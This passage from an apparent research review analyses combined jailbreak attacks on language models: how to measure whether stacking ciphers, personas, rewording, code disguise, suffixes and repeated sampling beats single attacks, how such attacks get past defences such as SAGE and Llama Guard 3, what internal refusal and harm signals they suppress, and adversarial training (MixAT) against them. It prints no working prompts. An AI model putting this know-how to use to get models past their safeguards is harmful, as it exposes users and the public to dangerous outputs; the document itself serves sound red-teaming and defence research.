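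An attacker's overall success rate also depends on the prompts that did not survive. If all of those failed, the pair in the example would succeed on 24 of 520 requests, or 4.6%.

A pair can also pass by chance, because any increase over the rate of its better part counts, and Bugnot and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests. With 134 requests, a measured rate of around 14% has a standard error of 3 percentage points. A pair exactly as strong as its better part would come out ahead nearly half the time, so some of the 7 to 18 passing pairs on each model probably passed by chance. Retesting them on new requests would show which ones did.

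The same reasoning strengthens the overall negative result. If most of the pairs that got through the filter were as strong as their better part, close to half should have passed the test by luck. Only about 10% to 27% did, so the extra step must have weakened the attack in most pairs, unless the mismatch in requests caused the failures.

The result applies to an unsophisticated attacker. Each chain had two steps in a fixed order, and the procedure did not change after a refusal. Bugnot and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound and expect that an attacker who adapts the chain could do better.

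### One combined try or two separate ones

Beating both parts is also a weaker result than it seems, because an attacker who knows two attacks can try them one after the other. On GPT-4 Turbo, false claims about what is ethical succeeded on 9.8% of requests and deliberately faulty arguments on 13.9%. Suppose that a prompt combining the two succeeded on 15%. It would pass the validity test. But separate tries, if independent, would succeed on

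$$1-(1-0.098)(1-0.139)\approx 22.3\%$$

of requests, so the combined prompt beats each part but not both tries.

Successes of two different attacks, like those of repeated tries, are seldom independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for two defences that tend to fail together, and the same algebra applies to two attacks. If the attacks succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their successes have correlation $\rho$, at least one succeeds with probability

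$$p_1+p_2-p_1p_2-\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran one automated attack repeatedly against Vicuna-7B and found a correlation of 0.62 between runs. The correlation between two different attacks may well be lower. At 0.62, trying the two attacks in the example separately would succeed on 16.0% of requests, instead of the 22.3% expected if they were independent. The combined prompt would succeed more often than separate tries only if the correlation exceeded about 0.71.

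Comparing one combined prompt with two separate ones is also slightly biased against the combination, because it gets half as many tries. The next table shows the success rates for the same example when each strategy gets two tries.

| Strategy | Tries independent | Correlation of 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| One try of the combination | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| One try of each part | 22.3% | 16.0% |
| Two tries of the stronger part | 25.9% | 18.4% |
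| Two tries of the combination | 27.8% | 19.8% |

Within each column, the combination has a higher success rate than its two parts once it gets a second try. But the results of repeating one prompt are probably more correlated than the results of trying two different attacks. If the repeats had a correlation of 0.62 and the two parts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 22.3% for the parts and 19.8% for the combination.

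No formula can settle such a case, because the answer depends on which requests each attack breaks. A tester has to give every strategy the same number of tries on the same requests and count how many each one breaks. If a study has already run both single attacks once on every request, the tester can compute the separate-tries baseline from the saved results for each request, without collecting new model responses.

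### From 14.3% to 71.4%

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, report a much larger gain than any of these. They attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by combining a request to contrast good and bad answers, an expert persona, and a demand that the model rate its own answer. They say the success rate rose from 14.3% with individual methods to 71.4% with the combination.

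The test used 70 prompts, ten in each of seven categories of harm, but the published rates are percentages of categories, so 14.3% means one category and 71.4% means five. The next table lists all eight on/off combinations of the three elements, with the results that Shida and colleagues report.

| Contrast | Persona | Self-rating | Categories broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | not reported |
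| on | off | off | 1 of 7 |
| off | on | off | not reported |
| off | off | on | not reported |
| on | on | off | 2 of 7 |
| on | off | on | 5 of 7 |
| off | on | on | 3 of 7 |
| on | on | on | 5 of 7 |

The contrast and the self-rating together did as well as all three elements, so the persona added nothing to that pair. There is no result for the self-rating alone, so we can't tell whether the pair is stronger than its parts. Combining them achieved nothing if the self-rating alone broke five categories, but they strengthened each other a great deal if it broke none. The only result for a single element is for the contrast, so the 14.3% describes that method and not "individual methods" in general.

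The numbers are also very small. If the full combination broke the same category as the contrast and four others, McNemar's test shows that a difference at least that large would occur by chance one time in eight. Shida and colleagues do not state how many of a category's ten prompts had to succeed for the category to count as broken. If one was enough, five broken categories could mean as few as five harmful answers out of 70.

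The results are a reason to test this model further, but they do not show that its defences against single attacks fail against combinations, because the table does not show how well those defences held for two of the three elements.

### Every on-off combination

With two elements, A and B, a complete test has four conditions: neither, A alone, B alone, and both. Write $r_{00}$, $r_{10}$, $r_{01}$ and $r_{11}$ for their success rates. The interaction is

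$$I=r_{11}-r_{10}-r_{01}+r_{00}$$

The interaction between attacks A and B is positive if adding B raises the success rate more when A is present than when A is absent. In the encoding tests on GPT-4, the success rate was 3% for plain requests, 9% and 6% for the two attacks used separately, and 34% for the combination, so the interaction is $34-9-6+3=22$ points.

A positive interaction in this sense does not guarantee that the combination beats separate tries, and whether an interaction is positive can depend on the scale. Suppose plain requests succeed 5% of the time, A alone 10%, B alone 20%, and both together 30%. Adding the separate gains predicts 25%, so the interaction is positive. One independent try of each would succeed at least once 28% of the time, which the combination also beats. But many statistical models multiply odds instead of adding percentages. A raises the odds of success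 by a factor of 2.1 and B by a factor of 4.75, which together predict 35%, so the interaction is negative on this scale. A tester should choose the scale before seeing the results. For a defender, the most useful comparison is with separate tries, because the attacker could make those instead.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, used the complete design to test all eight combinations of three role-play prompt components: a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task. When they removed a component, they kept the wording and order of the remaining text the same. They also paired every harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and tested both under all eight conditions. The harmless requests show whether a wrapper makes the model less useful in general, as an unreadable encoding would.

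The effect of each component depended on which others were present. Chowdhury and colleagues estimated the interaction between the scenario and the closing instructions at +35.0 points without the persona and −9.2 points with it, although the interval around the negative estimate includes zero. If they had tested only prompts with a persona, they might have concluded that these two components do not help each other. For the later experiments, they used one set of requests to choose which component additions to study and other requests to evaluate them, so that additions that had done well by chance would not bias the results.

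To run fewer tests, testers often remove one element at a time from the full combination. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), which concerns a quite different use of language models, explains that if two elements help only together, changing one at a time does not reveal it. The study ran eight of the sixteen possible combinations of its four elements, chosen so that the effect of each element could be separated from the effects of pairs.

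A jailbreak test of four elements (A, B, C and D) needs all sixteen on-off conditions if it is meant to measure how pairs of elements interact. A half-design, which runs only eight of them, can't separate the interaction between A and B from the one between C and D. With five elements, a well-chosen half (16 of 32 conditions) can separate all the pairwise interactions from one another, as long as interactions among three or more elements are negligible. The twelve transformations that Bugnot and colleagues used would give 4,096 on-off combinations, without counting different orders.

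Using the same requests in every condition matters because some prompts succeed much more easily than others. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) includes a regression that gives every prompt its own baseline. A prompt one standard deviation easier than average had nearly seven times the odds of success. Without such an adjustment, a combination tested on slightly easier requests could seem to have an effect of its own.

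### A second weakness that made an attack weaker

An experiment that leaves out some conditions can still show whether a combination beats its stronger part, as long as it tests the combination and that part. In *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound*, Addagada (2026) took an attack that disguises a harmful request as a gap in a data set and added a demand for the answer in another language. Models often have less safety training in languages other than English, so the added demand could make the attack stronger. The table gives success rates on two Gemini models, with 30 requests per cell.

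| Model and requests | English | Spanish | Hindi | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite, general harm | 80.0% | 72.4% | 46.7% | 56.7% |
| Flash, general harm | 89.7% | 83.3% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
| Flash-Lite, financial abuse | 96.7% | 90.0% | 69.0% | 100.0% |
| Flash, financial abuse | 100.0% | 62.1% | 60.0% | 33.3% |

Eleven of the twelve combinations did worse than the same attack in English. Addagada calculates that a result this uneven would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time, but that calculation treats the twelve comparisons as independent. Each English result is the baseline for three comparisons, so one English score that was high by chance would make three combinations look worse. The fall from 100% to 33% is too large to explain that way, and it reappeared in a smaller repeat of the test with a second judge from another company.

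The attack already succeeded 97% to 100% of the time in English on financial abuse, so the experiment could have detected a loss there but hardly a gain. To test for an interaction, each part must succeed often enough to show that it works, but not so often that the combination has no room to improve. Addagada also did not test the languages without the structural attack, so the results show that the extra demand weakened the attack but not what the demand does alone.

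The judge required a specific and usable answer, and answers in Hindi or Arabic were often vaguer. On the financial requests, the stronger model also frequently replied in English instead of the requested language. A test that counted only refusals would have missed the vagueness and might have ranked the combinations differently.

### Equal numbers of tries

In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined repeated sampling with an attack that presents the request as program code. They tested the combination against SAGE, a defence that has the model assess each request before answering. On Llama-3.1-8B, a single try of the code attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and 100 tries with random character noise succeeded on 3% of requests. One hundred tries of the code attack succeeded on 67%, about nine times the sum of those two rates. On two other open models, the combination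 succeeded on 22% and 15% of requests.

The sum of the separate success rates is a poor baseline, because it counts one try of the code attack but the combination gets 100. If each try had a 4.7% chance of succeeding on any request, 100 independent tries would succeed on 99% of requests. A rise from 4.7% to 67% therefore does not show that the code format and the repetition strengthen each other.

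Zhang and colleagues also compared attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, giving each one 100 tries. They tested the code format separately from rewording and included Llama Guard 3, a classifier that screens prompts before the model sees them. The table shows how many of 100 requests each attack succeeded on.

| Prompt | No defence | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, repeated unchanged | 52 | 7 | 5 |
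| Plain, reworded each time | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| Code, repeated unchanged | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Code, reworded each time | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Combining the code format with rewording did not clearly beat the stronger of the two alone against either SAGE or Llama Guard 3. Against SAGE, the code format raised the number from 7 to 67. Adding rewording raised it to 74, but the interval for that difference runs from −2 to 16. Against Llama Guard 3, rewording had the larger effect. It raised the number from 13 to 57 for prompts in code, whereas adding code to reworded prompts raised it only from 52 to 57, with an interval from −8 to 17 for the difference. The interaction for Llama Guard 3 is $57-13-52+5=-3$, so nothing suggests that the two changes strengthen each other there.

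Combining code with rewording could still help an attacker who doesn't know which defence is in place. Plain code succeeded on only 13 requests against Llama Guard 3, while reworded code succeeded on more than half against either defence. Showing this advantage requires testing against more than one defence.

Many of the successful attacks also produced answers of little practical use. When Zhang and colleagues counted only answers with practically useful detail, the number of requests broken by repeated code fell from 67 to 24.

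### Attackers who search for combinations

Real attackers can change their approach after seeing the result, so they aren't limited to two fixed steps. *RedDarwin* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent revises and combines 47 published attacks and looks for new ones. Revising single attacks improved 44 of the 47 and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. Many of the strongest attacks came from new combinations of mechanisms rather than from one dominant technique.

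This is some of the best evidence that combining attacks helps an attacker who can search. But searching also helps without combining, since revision alone multiplied the average success rate by 2.5. A combination found through a long search should therefore be compared with single attacks developed through an equally long search, so that gains from searching aren't attributed to combining.

Some systems with "composition" in their names mainly choose well among single attacks. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a program that learns which tactic to pair with which request. It substantially outperformed other adaptive methods on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, but in that test it picked one tactic per request from 500 candidates. This is a union attack, as defined earlier, so its success provides little evidence about whether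 tactics are stronger together.

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) studies the same kind of choice among known jailbreaks. Trying every jailbreak on every request is the strongest strategy but takes the most tries, and a program that learns from earlier results can use fewer. Allowing the program several passes raised its success rate significantly. Single attacks tried separately are therefore a stronger baseline when the attacker chooses their order intelligently, and a combined prompt that beats a random selection of them may not beat a learned selection.

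Attackers do not always benefit from adapting to refusals. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacking model had ten turns per run to learn from its failures, with 20 runs on each of 100 requests. In initial experiments, it did no better than ten independent repeats of its first turn would have. Optimising the attacker's instructions then raised its single-turn success rate from 20% to 26%.

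## Finding out whether attack types exploit the same weakness

Success rates show which attacks get past a model, alone or together, but not how they do it. If ciphers, role-play and rewording all work by weakening the same internal signal, strengthening that signal could stop all three, and perhaps new attacks too. If each exploits a different weakness, a defender has to guard against each type separately, and protection against known attacks may not extend to new ones.

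### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why safety training fails. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a prompt can ban the usual wording of refusals, which looks like a harmless instruction. Following it makes a refusal harder to phrase, and once the model has begun to answer, its original training on text makes it more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly.

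Wei and colleagues checked that the content of these instructions mattered by changing it and keeping the format. On GPT-4, reversing the ban cut successes from 8 of 32 requests to none. Replacing a prescribed opening with a neutral greeting cut them from 7 to 2, a difference that could be due to chance.

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model's original training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training, so the model may be able to follow a request in Base64 without having learned to refuse one. If this is right, new abilities should bring new weaknesses. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not read Base64, gave harmful answers to 3% of encoded requests, while GPT-4 gave them to 34%. A popular role-play attack showed the opposite trend, succeeding on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% to GPT-4.

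The two explanations lead to different predictions about combined attacks. Under competing objectives, each added instruction that conflicts with refusing should increase the pressure to comply. Under mismatched generalisation, a combination can succeed because it is less like the safety training data than either of its parts, provided the model can still read it. The two failures might also complement each other, with an encoding making the model less likely to start a refusal and the instructions making a refusal harder to give. Wei and colleagues' three-part combination used this approach, but it did not clearly do better than trying attacks separately.

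### Too many tasks at once

Shida and colleagues propose that combinations can also work by overloading the model. In their account, following instructions, keeping track of context and judging safety all draw on the same limited resources, so a prompt with several demanding tasks leaves too little for judging safety. They regard the self-rating in their combined attack on gpt-oss-20b as one of these demanding tasks.

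Shida and colleagues' experiment can't separate overload from the other explanations. Asking the model to rate its answer presupposes that it will give one, so competing objectives could explain why the request has an effect. They also cite mismatched generalisation, suggesting that the model had learned to handle each element alone but not the combination. None of their conditions changed only the load. Adding the persona to the other two elements increased the load but not the success rate.

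Wei and colleagues tested an attack that comes closer to isolating the effect of load. It placed the harmful request among unrelated ones, and succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-4 and 47% on Claude v1.3, compared with 3% and 0% for plain requests. They attribute its success to mismatched generalisation, since safety training probably included few such prompts, but overload would explain it just as well.

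A better test would keep the harmful request fixed and pair it with a harmless side task at several levels of difficulty, such as summing two numbers or twenty. A control prompt would contain equally long text in the same format but no task. If overload is the cause, attack success and the model's mistakes on harmless requests should both rise with the difficulty of the task. If the unfamiliar format is the cause, the control alone should produce most of the increase in attack success.

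If attacks succeed because the model runs short of resources, giving a reasoning model a larger reasoning budget should restore its refusals. However, Shida and colleagues suggest that encouraging deliberation could add to the load on those resources. Researchers testing the resource-shortage explanation would therefore have to decide beforehand which result counts against it, because otherwise it could explain both a rise in refusals and the lack of one.

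### A shared direction in the activations

As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers often look for a direction in these numbers that separates two sets of prompts, $D^+$ and $D^-$. If $h(x)$ stands for the activations on prompt $x$ at a chosen layer and token, the usual method takes the difference between the averages:

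$$v=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}h(x)$$

They can then steer the model by adding a positive or negative multiple of $v$ to its activations while it runs. If its behaviour changes, the direction has some causal influence.

In a study of 25 jailbreak types and four models, *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) computed such vectors for individual types by comparing requests with and without the jailbreak. Steering with the vector from one type reduced the success of other types to between 0% and 14%, compared with 57% to 71% for a random vector, so merely disturbing the activations did not explain the reduction. In the version published in 2026, Ball and colleagues conclude that dissimilar jailbreaks may exploit a common mechanism. As a candidate, they examined whether jailbreaks weaken the model's internal signal that a prompt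 is harmful, and found that effective ones noticeably did.

However, the amount of weakening did not correspond to how often a jailbreak succeeded, so this signal is at most part of the explanation. The study also left out multi-turn attacks, Base64 and a simple letter-substitution cipher, which seem among the most likely to work differently.

A jailbreak vector could also stop several types of attack by making the model more likely to refuse in general, even if the attacks work in different ways. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks the model cannot do. At the reported strengths, steering along almost any of these directions made three models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. Testing a jailbreak vector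 on harmless requests would help show whether it repairs a specific weakness or makes the model refuse more in general.

### Jailbreaks that transfer between models

If an attack developed on one model also works on another, it probably does not depend on a quirk of the first model's safety training. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 attacks to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each prompt from 20 open models. They measured a prompt's strength on a model by the average score a judge gave its answers, and counted the prompt as a success if any answer scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

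They measured the similarity of two models on 10,000 harmless prompts, so that refusals would not affect the result. For each model, they linked every prompt to the 100 others with the closest activations. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two sets of links, the similarity is the share of links that both models have in common:

$$\frac{|G_1\cap G_2|}{|G_1\cup G_2|}$$

A prompt's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on another when the models were very similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

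Angell and colleagues then made models more similar on purpose. They trained a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the student's safety training, they mixed in 5,120 of its own refusals. In the largest of three experiments, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, although the student's training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. The researchers infer that jailbreaks exploit something in how models represent text, not only gaps in safety training.

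The refusals could have contributed to this result. If they made the student harder to jailbreak, fewer prompts would count as strong against it, and the remaining ones might be better at jailbreaking any model. Training the student on the same refusals but a different model's harmless answers would test this.

The main limitation is that transfer concerns one attack on several models, whereas a defender usually has one model and several attacks. Role-play and encoding could each transfer well and still exploit different weaknesses. The published version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), however, reports that persona attacks transfer far more often than ciphers, and attributes this to ciphers exploiting peculiarities of individual models. Some ciphers may also fail to transfer because the second model can't read them.

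### Evidence for separate causes

Wei and colleagues' role-play attacks never succeeded on Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role-play. The model even refused a harmless request placed inside them. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of their 28 attacks worked, so whatever blocked role-play did not protect the model in general. Huang's string transformations also succeeded on partly different requests.

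Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked for a shared cause of successful jailbreaks inside five open models. They applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the last token of the prompt whether the attack would succeed. On attack types included in the training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on two models and more than 80% on the other three, compared with 50% for guessing.

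Kirch and colleagues then left out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn, training their probes on the other nine. Average accuracy on the left-out attack was mostly below 70%, and often worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety training. They conclude that different attacks rely on different features, but acknowledge that there might be a universal feature their probes could not find.

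The probes may also have learned to recognise individual attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median attack succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%, so a probe could predict success fairly well by identifying which attack was used. That would not help with an unfamiliar attack, even if all the attacks exploited the same weakness. Training a probe on attacks with similar success rates would be a clearer test.

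Refusal also seems to depend on more than one direction. Joad and colleagues start from a 2024 finding that removing a single direction could stop a model from refusing. They computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, and most pairs had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. On Gemma 2, removing any one of these directions stopped at most 14% of refusals, but removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together stopped 81%. They explain this by a shared core of internal features with more specialised ones around it. They compared kinds of refusal, not kinds of jailbreak, and used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

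*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies sets of up to five perpendicular directions that control refusal in all the models tested. Any weighted sum of the directions in a set also controls refusal, as long as none of the weights are negative.

Some of the features behind refusal act as backups for others. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) searched two small models for features whose removal made the model answer harmful requests. Of the 110 they found in Llama-3.1-8B, 77 had been inactive on those requests. Removing all 110 got about 600 of 861 requests past refusal, while removing only the active ones got 372 past. The inactive features probably switch on when others are missing, so an attack that suppresses one part of the refusal mechanism may still fail.

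### Different routes past the same defence

A single fix can stop attacks that work in different ways if they all have to get past the same step. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives a reason to expect this. It reports that steering along a harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse instructions without changing its judgement of whether they are harmful. An attack could therefore interfere with the judgement or with the refusal that normally follows.

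*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals for three attacks, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The table shows the pattern for successful jailbreaks on Llama.

| Attack | Harm signal after the prompt | Refusal signal after the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | present | suppressed | strong |
| Rewording | suppressed | present | strong |
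| Request disguised as code | suppressed | suppressed | moderate |

The common mechanism that Ball and colleagues proposed, a weakened harm signal, therefore fits two of these attacks but not the persona. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites an earlier study in which models represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. With rewording, the model answered even though the refusal signal was present, so that signal alone evidently doesn't decide the outcome.

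The last column suggests where a shared repair could act. Once the model starts to produce harmful text, the harm signal returns to some extent under all three attacks, but by then the model has usually committed to answering. Chua and colleagues trained models so that both signals become active together on harmful requests, after the prompt and during the answer. The average success rate of four attacks fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which may account for part of the drop. Still, the result suggests that one repair can make several attacks less successful, even when they affect the model differently.

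Kumar and Ahuja argue for explaining each jailbreak separately, since the same strategy may work on requests about violence but fail on those about cyberattacks. Their method compares a successful jailbreak with the plain request that the model refused, then copies features from the refused request into the jailbreak, one feature at one token at a time, until the model refuses again. On a Llama model this took six changes on average. The most important changes in early layers were at the tokens of the user's request, while those in later layers were almost entirely at punctuation and the fixed tokens that follow every request. This would fit attacks that begin differently and converge on a common step, but doesn't establish that they do.

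### What each view predicts for combinations

The combined strength of two attacks depends both on whether they exploit the same weakness and on how the model's defences work together. Three simplified cases illustrate this. In each, attack A succeeds on 20% of requests and attack B on 30%, and neither makes the other less readable.

| How the attacks work | A or B, in separate tries | A and B in one prompt |
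|---|---|---|
| Both lower the same signal | 30% | 50% |
| Each exploits its own weakness | 44% | 44% |
| Each disables one of two checks | 44% | 100% |

Suppose that attacks A and B lower the same signal, and that requests start with signals spread evenly between 0 and 10 points above the level at which the model stops refusing. A lowers the signal by 2 points and B by 3. B then breaks every request that A does, so trying both separately breaks no more requests than B alone, but combining them lowers the signal by 5 points and breaks half of the requests.

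If attacks A and B exploit separate weaknesses, they succeed on independent sets of requests, and a prompt combining them works on any request where A or B alone would have worked. Combining them lets the attacker make one attempt instead of two, but it doesn't succeed on any additional requests.

In the last model, a request gets an answer only if it passes both checks. The first check misses 30% of requests and the second misses 20%, independently. Attack A disables the first check, so it succeeds on the 20% of requests that the second misses. Attack B disables the second check, so it succeeds on the 30% that the first misses. Using both attacks disables both checks, so every request gets an answer. The backup features that Prakash and colleagues found could produce a milder version of this if one attack suppressed the active features and another suppressed their replacements. Combining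 a persona with rewording could also do so, since in Chua and colleagues' measurements each suppressed the signal that the other left active.

Trying the attacks separately helps distinguish a shared signal from the other two models, and combining them in one prompt helps distinguish those two from each other. Random variation obscures the pattern, so the comparison also needs the repeated-attack control described earlier. None of the three models fits Bugnot and colleagues' mostly weaker pairs well, probably because one transformation often spoiled the other before the language model's defences mattered.

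## Training a model to resist combined attacks

A developer who knows several attacks can train a model on all of them, as researchers did with image classifiers. Finding attacks to train on is harder with text, because a search for a damaging prompt has to try discrete tokens, while gradients quickly lead to a damaging change in an image. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) identifies the computation needed for this search as the main limit on training with real prompts. Many researchers therefore attack the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input. The noise they add usually doesn't match anything a user could type, but gradients can find damaging noise in a few steps.

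Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, trained models on both reworded prompts and embedding noise. One method combined the two as a union, and another combined them as a composition.

### Noise or rewording, and noise on rewording

Let $R(x)$ be a set of rewordings of a harmful request $x$, and write $x+\delta$ for the request's embeddings with noise $\delta$ added. The first method, DualAT, trains on rewordings or noise:

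$$N_{\text{Dual}}(x)=R(x)\ \cup\ \{x+\delta:\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

MixAT adds the noise to the rewordings:

$$N_{\text{Mix}}(x)=\{x'+\delta:\ x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

If $R(x)$ also contains the unchanged request, the second set contains the first. Both methods use rewordings for a share $\alpha$ of the training batches, normally half, and plain requests with noise for the rest. The methods differ only in whether they also add noise to the rewordings.

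The rewordings come from an attack in which another language model rephrases a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. MixAT then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of harmful requests, and with probability $\alpha$ replace them with rewordings.
2. Take ten gradient steps to find the noise, within the limit $\varepsilon$, that most increases the probability of a harmful answer.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the attacked requests and on a sample of ordinary conversations.

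Suppose that $\hat x$ is the attacked request, $y_h$ a harmful answer and $y_s$ a refusal, and that an ordinary request $u$ has the answer $a$. The loss, averaged over the data, is

$$\mathcal{L}=\log P_\theta(y_h\mid\hat x)\;-\;\log P_\theta(y_s\mid\hat x)\;-\;\log P_\theta(a\mid u)$$

Reducing the first term makes the harmful answer less likely, and reducing the second makes the refusal more likely. The third term keeps the model answering ordinary requests. Without it, the model could reduce the first two by refusing everything. The refusal is always "Sorry, I can't do that."

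### Results on Zephyr-7B

Dékány and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Zephyr-7B, an open model that answered 85% of their harmful requests without any attack. They tested it on 40 HarmBench requests, both without an attack and with six different attacks. The at-least-one rate in the table covers all seven conditions. The last column shows the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered. R2D2 is an older method that searches for new suffixes throughout training.

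| Trained on | Suffix | Persuasive rewording | Human-written jailbreaks | At least one | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 85.0 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 0.0 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| Noise on plain requests | 12.5 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 75.0 | 45.6 |
| Rewordings | 55.0 | 2.5 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| DualAT | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
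| MixAT | 12.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT, noise only on rewordings | 2.5 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 93.6 |
| MixAT with suffixes | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

Training on suffixes stopped suffix attacks, but persuasive rewording still succeeded on 65% of requests. A model trained on rewordings resisted those but still failed on 55% of requests when attacked with suffixes. For each model, at least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of requests. DualAT reduced this rate to 22.5%, MixAT to 15.0%, and MixAT with some suffixes in the training mix to 7.5%. The paper's text gives 12.5% for MixAT instead of 15.0%, a difference of one request. Three runs of the attacks gave 12.5%, 17.5% and 15.0%.

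DualAT failed on nine requests and MixAT on six, which is too small a difference to show that composition is better. But Dékány and colleagues also trained models with both methods at nine values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9, and MixAT had the lower at-least-one rate at eight of them. Its rate averaged 14%, compared with 38% for DualAT.

Noise seems to help more when it is added on top of a rewording. MixAT might instead have an advantage only because it adds noise to every batch, but the results at low values of $\alpha$ count against this. With $\alpha=0.1$, the two methods treat 90% of batches in the same way, yet the at-least-one rate was 22.5% for MixAT and 47.5% for the other method. The gap was wider at 0.2 (20% and 72.5%) and at 0.3 (10% and 65%). These are single runs, however, and repeated attacks on one noise-trained model gave rates from 40% to 70%.

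Combining the two ingredients also helps much more than their separate effects would predict. Training with noise on plain requests left 75% of requests open to at least one attack, and training with rewordings but no noise left 77.5% open. Training with noise on every rewording left 12.5% open. That last model never saw a plain harmful request in training, and plain requests still succeeded against it 7.5% of the time.

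A larger test with 240 requests supports the low rate for MixAT. It left out suffix attacks, which would have taken six days per model. At least one attack succeeded against MixAT on 6.7% of the requests, compared with 56.2% for a published model trained on noise alone.

None of these tests combined attacks in a single prompt, so the at-least-one rate doesn't cover combinations such as a persuasive rewording with an optimised suffix. The results show that training on a composition of attacks helps against a union of attacks, where each is tried separately. Only someone with the model's weights can use the composition from training, because embedding noise can't be typed into a chat window. Several of the attacks searched against the trained model, but they used standard algorithms that weren't redesigned to exploit MixAT's weaknesses.

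### A conflict between attacks, or gaps in the training

Training a model against suffix attacks still left it vulnerable to rewording attacks, and vice versa. This may be because resisting one attack makes it harder to resist the other, or because each training set was incomplete.

On Zephyr, training against one attack also made the other less successful, the opposite of what a conflict would cause. Suffix training lowered the success of persuasive rewording from 87.5% to 65%, and rewording training lowered the success of suffixes from 85% to 55%. MixAT with suffixes, which trains on both, did about as well as the two specialists, with attack success rates of 2.5% and 0%, compared with 0% and 2.5% for the specialists on their own attacks. However, joint training on images reduced robustness by about four or five points per attack, and the 40 requests tested here are too few to rule out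 a loss of that size.

Training a language model to resist more attacks can also make it refuse more harmless requests. But MixAT with suffixes answered 56.4% of harmless requests, more than the suffix specialist did. Missing coverage therefore explains the Zephyr results better than a conflict does.

Training also weakened most attacks that it did not include. In TAP and PAIR, an attacking model refines its prompts after seeing the target's answers. Training on reworded requests reduced TAP's success rate from 85% to 5% and PAIR's from 97.5% to 15%. Both attacks also reword requests, so they resemble the training data. A many-example attack, which resembles it less, succeeded on 94% of requests to the original Llama-3-8B and on 8% after MixAT, although it never worked on models trained with noise alone.

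A trained model's resistance can vary with the harmful requests as well as with the attack. PAIR succeeded against R2D2 on 7.5% of the HarmBench requests but on 87.5% of a set of harmful requests from XSTest. Its success rate against MixAT was 0% on both sets.

The best evidence for a conflict comes from Qwen2.5-32B. Training it on rewordings alone raised the success rate of AutoDAN, which evolves a long role-play prompt, from 17.5% to 55% (from 7 requests to 22). By McNemar's test, a change this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, even if none of the original 7 requests were among the 22. The success rate also rose from 70% to 80% for suffixes and from 10% to 17.5% for plain requests, but those changes are small enough to be chance.

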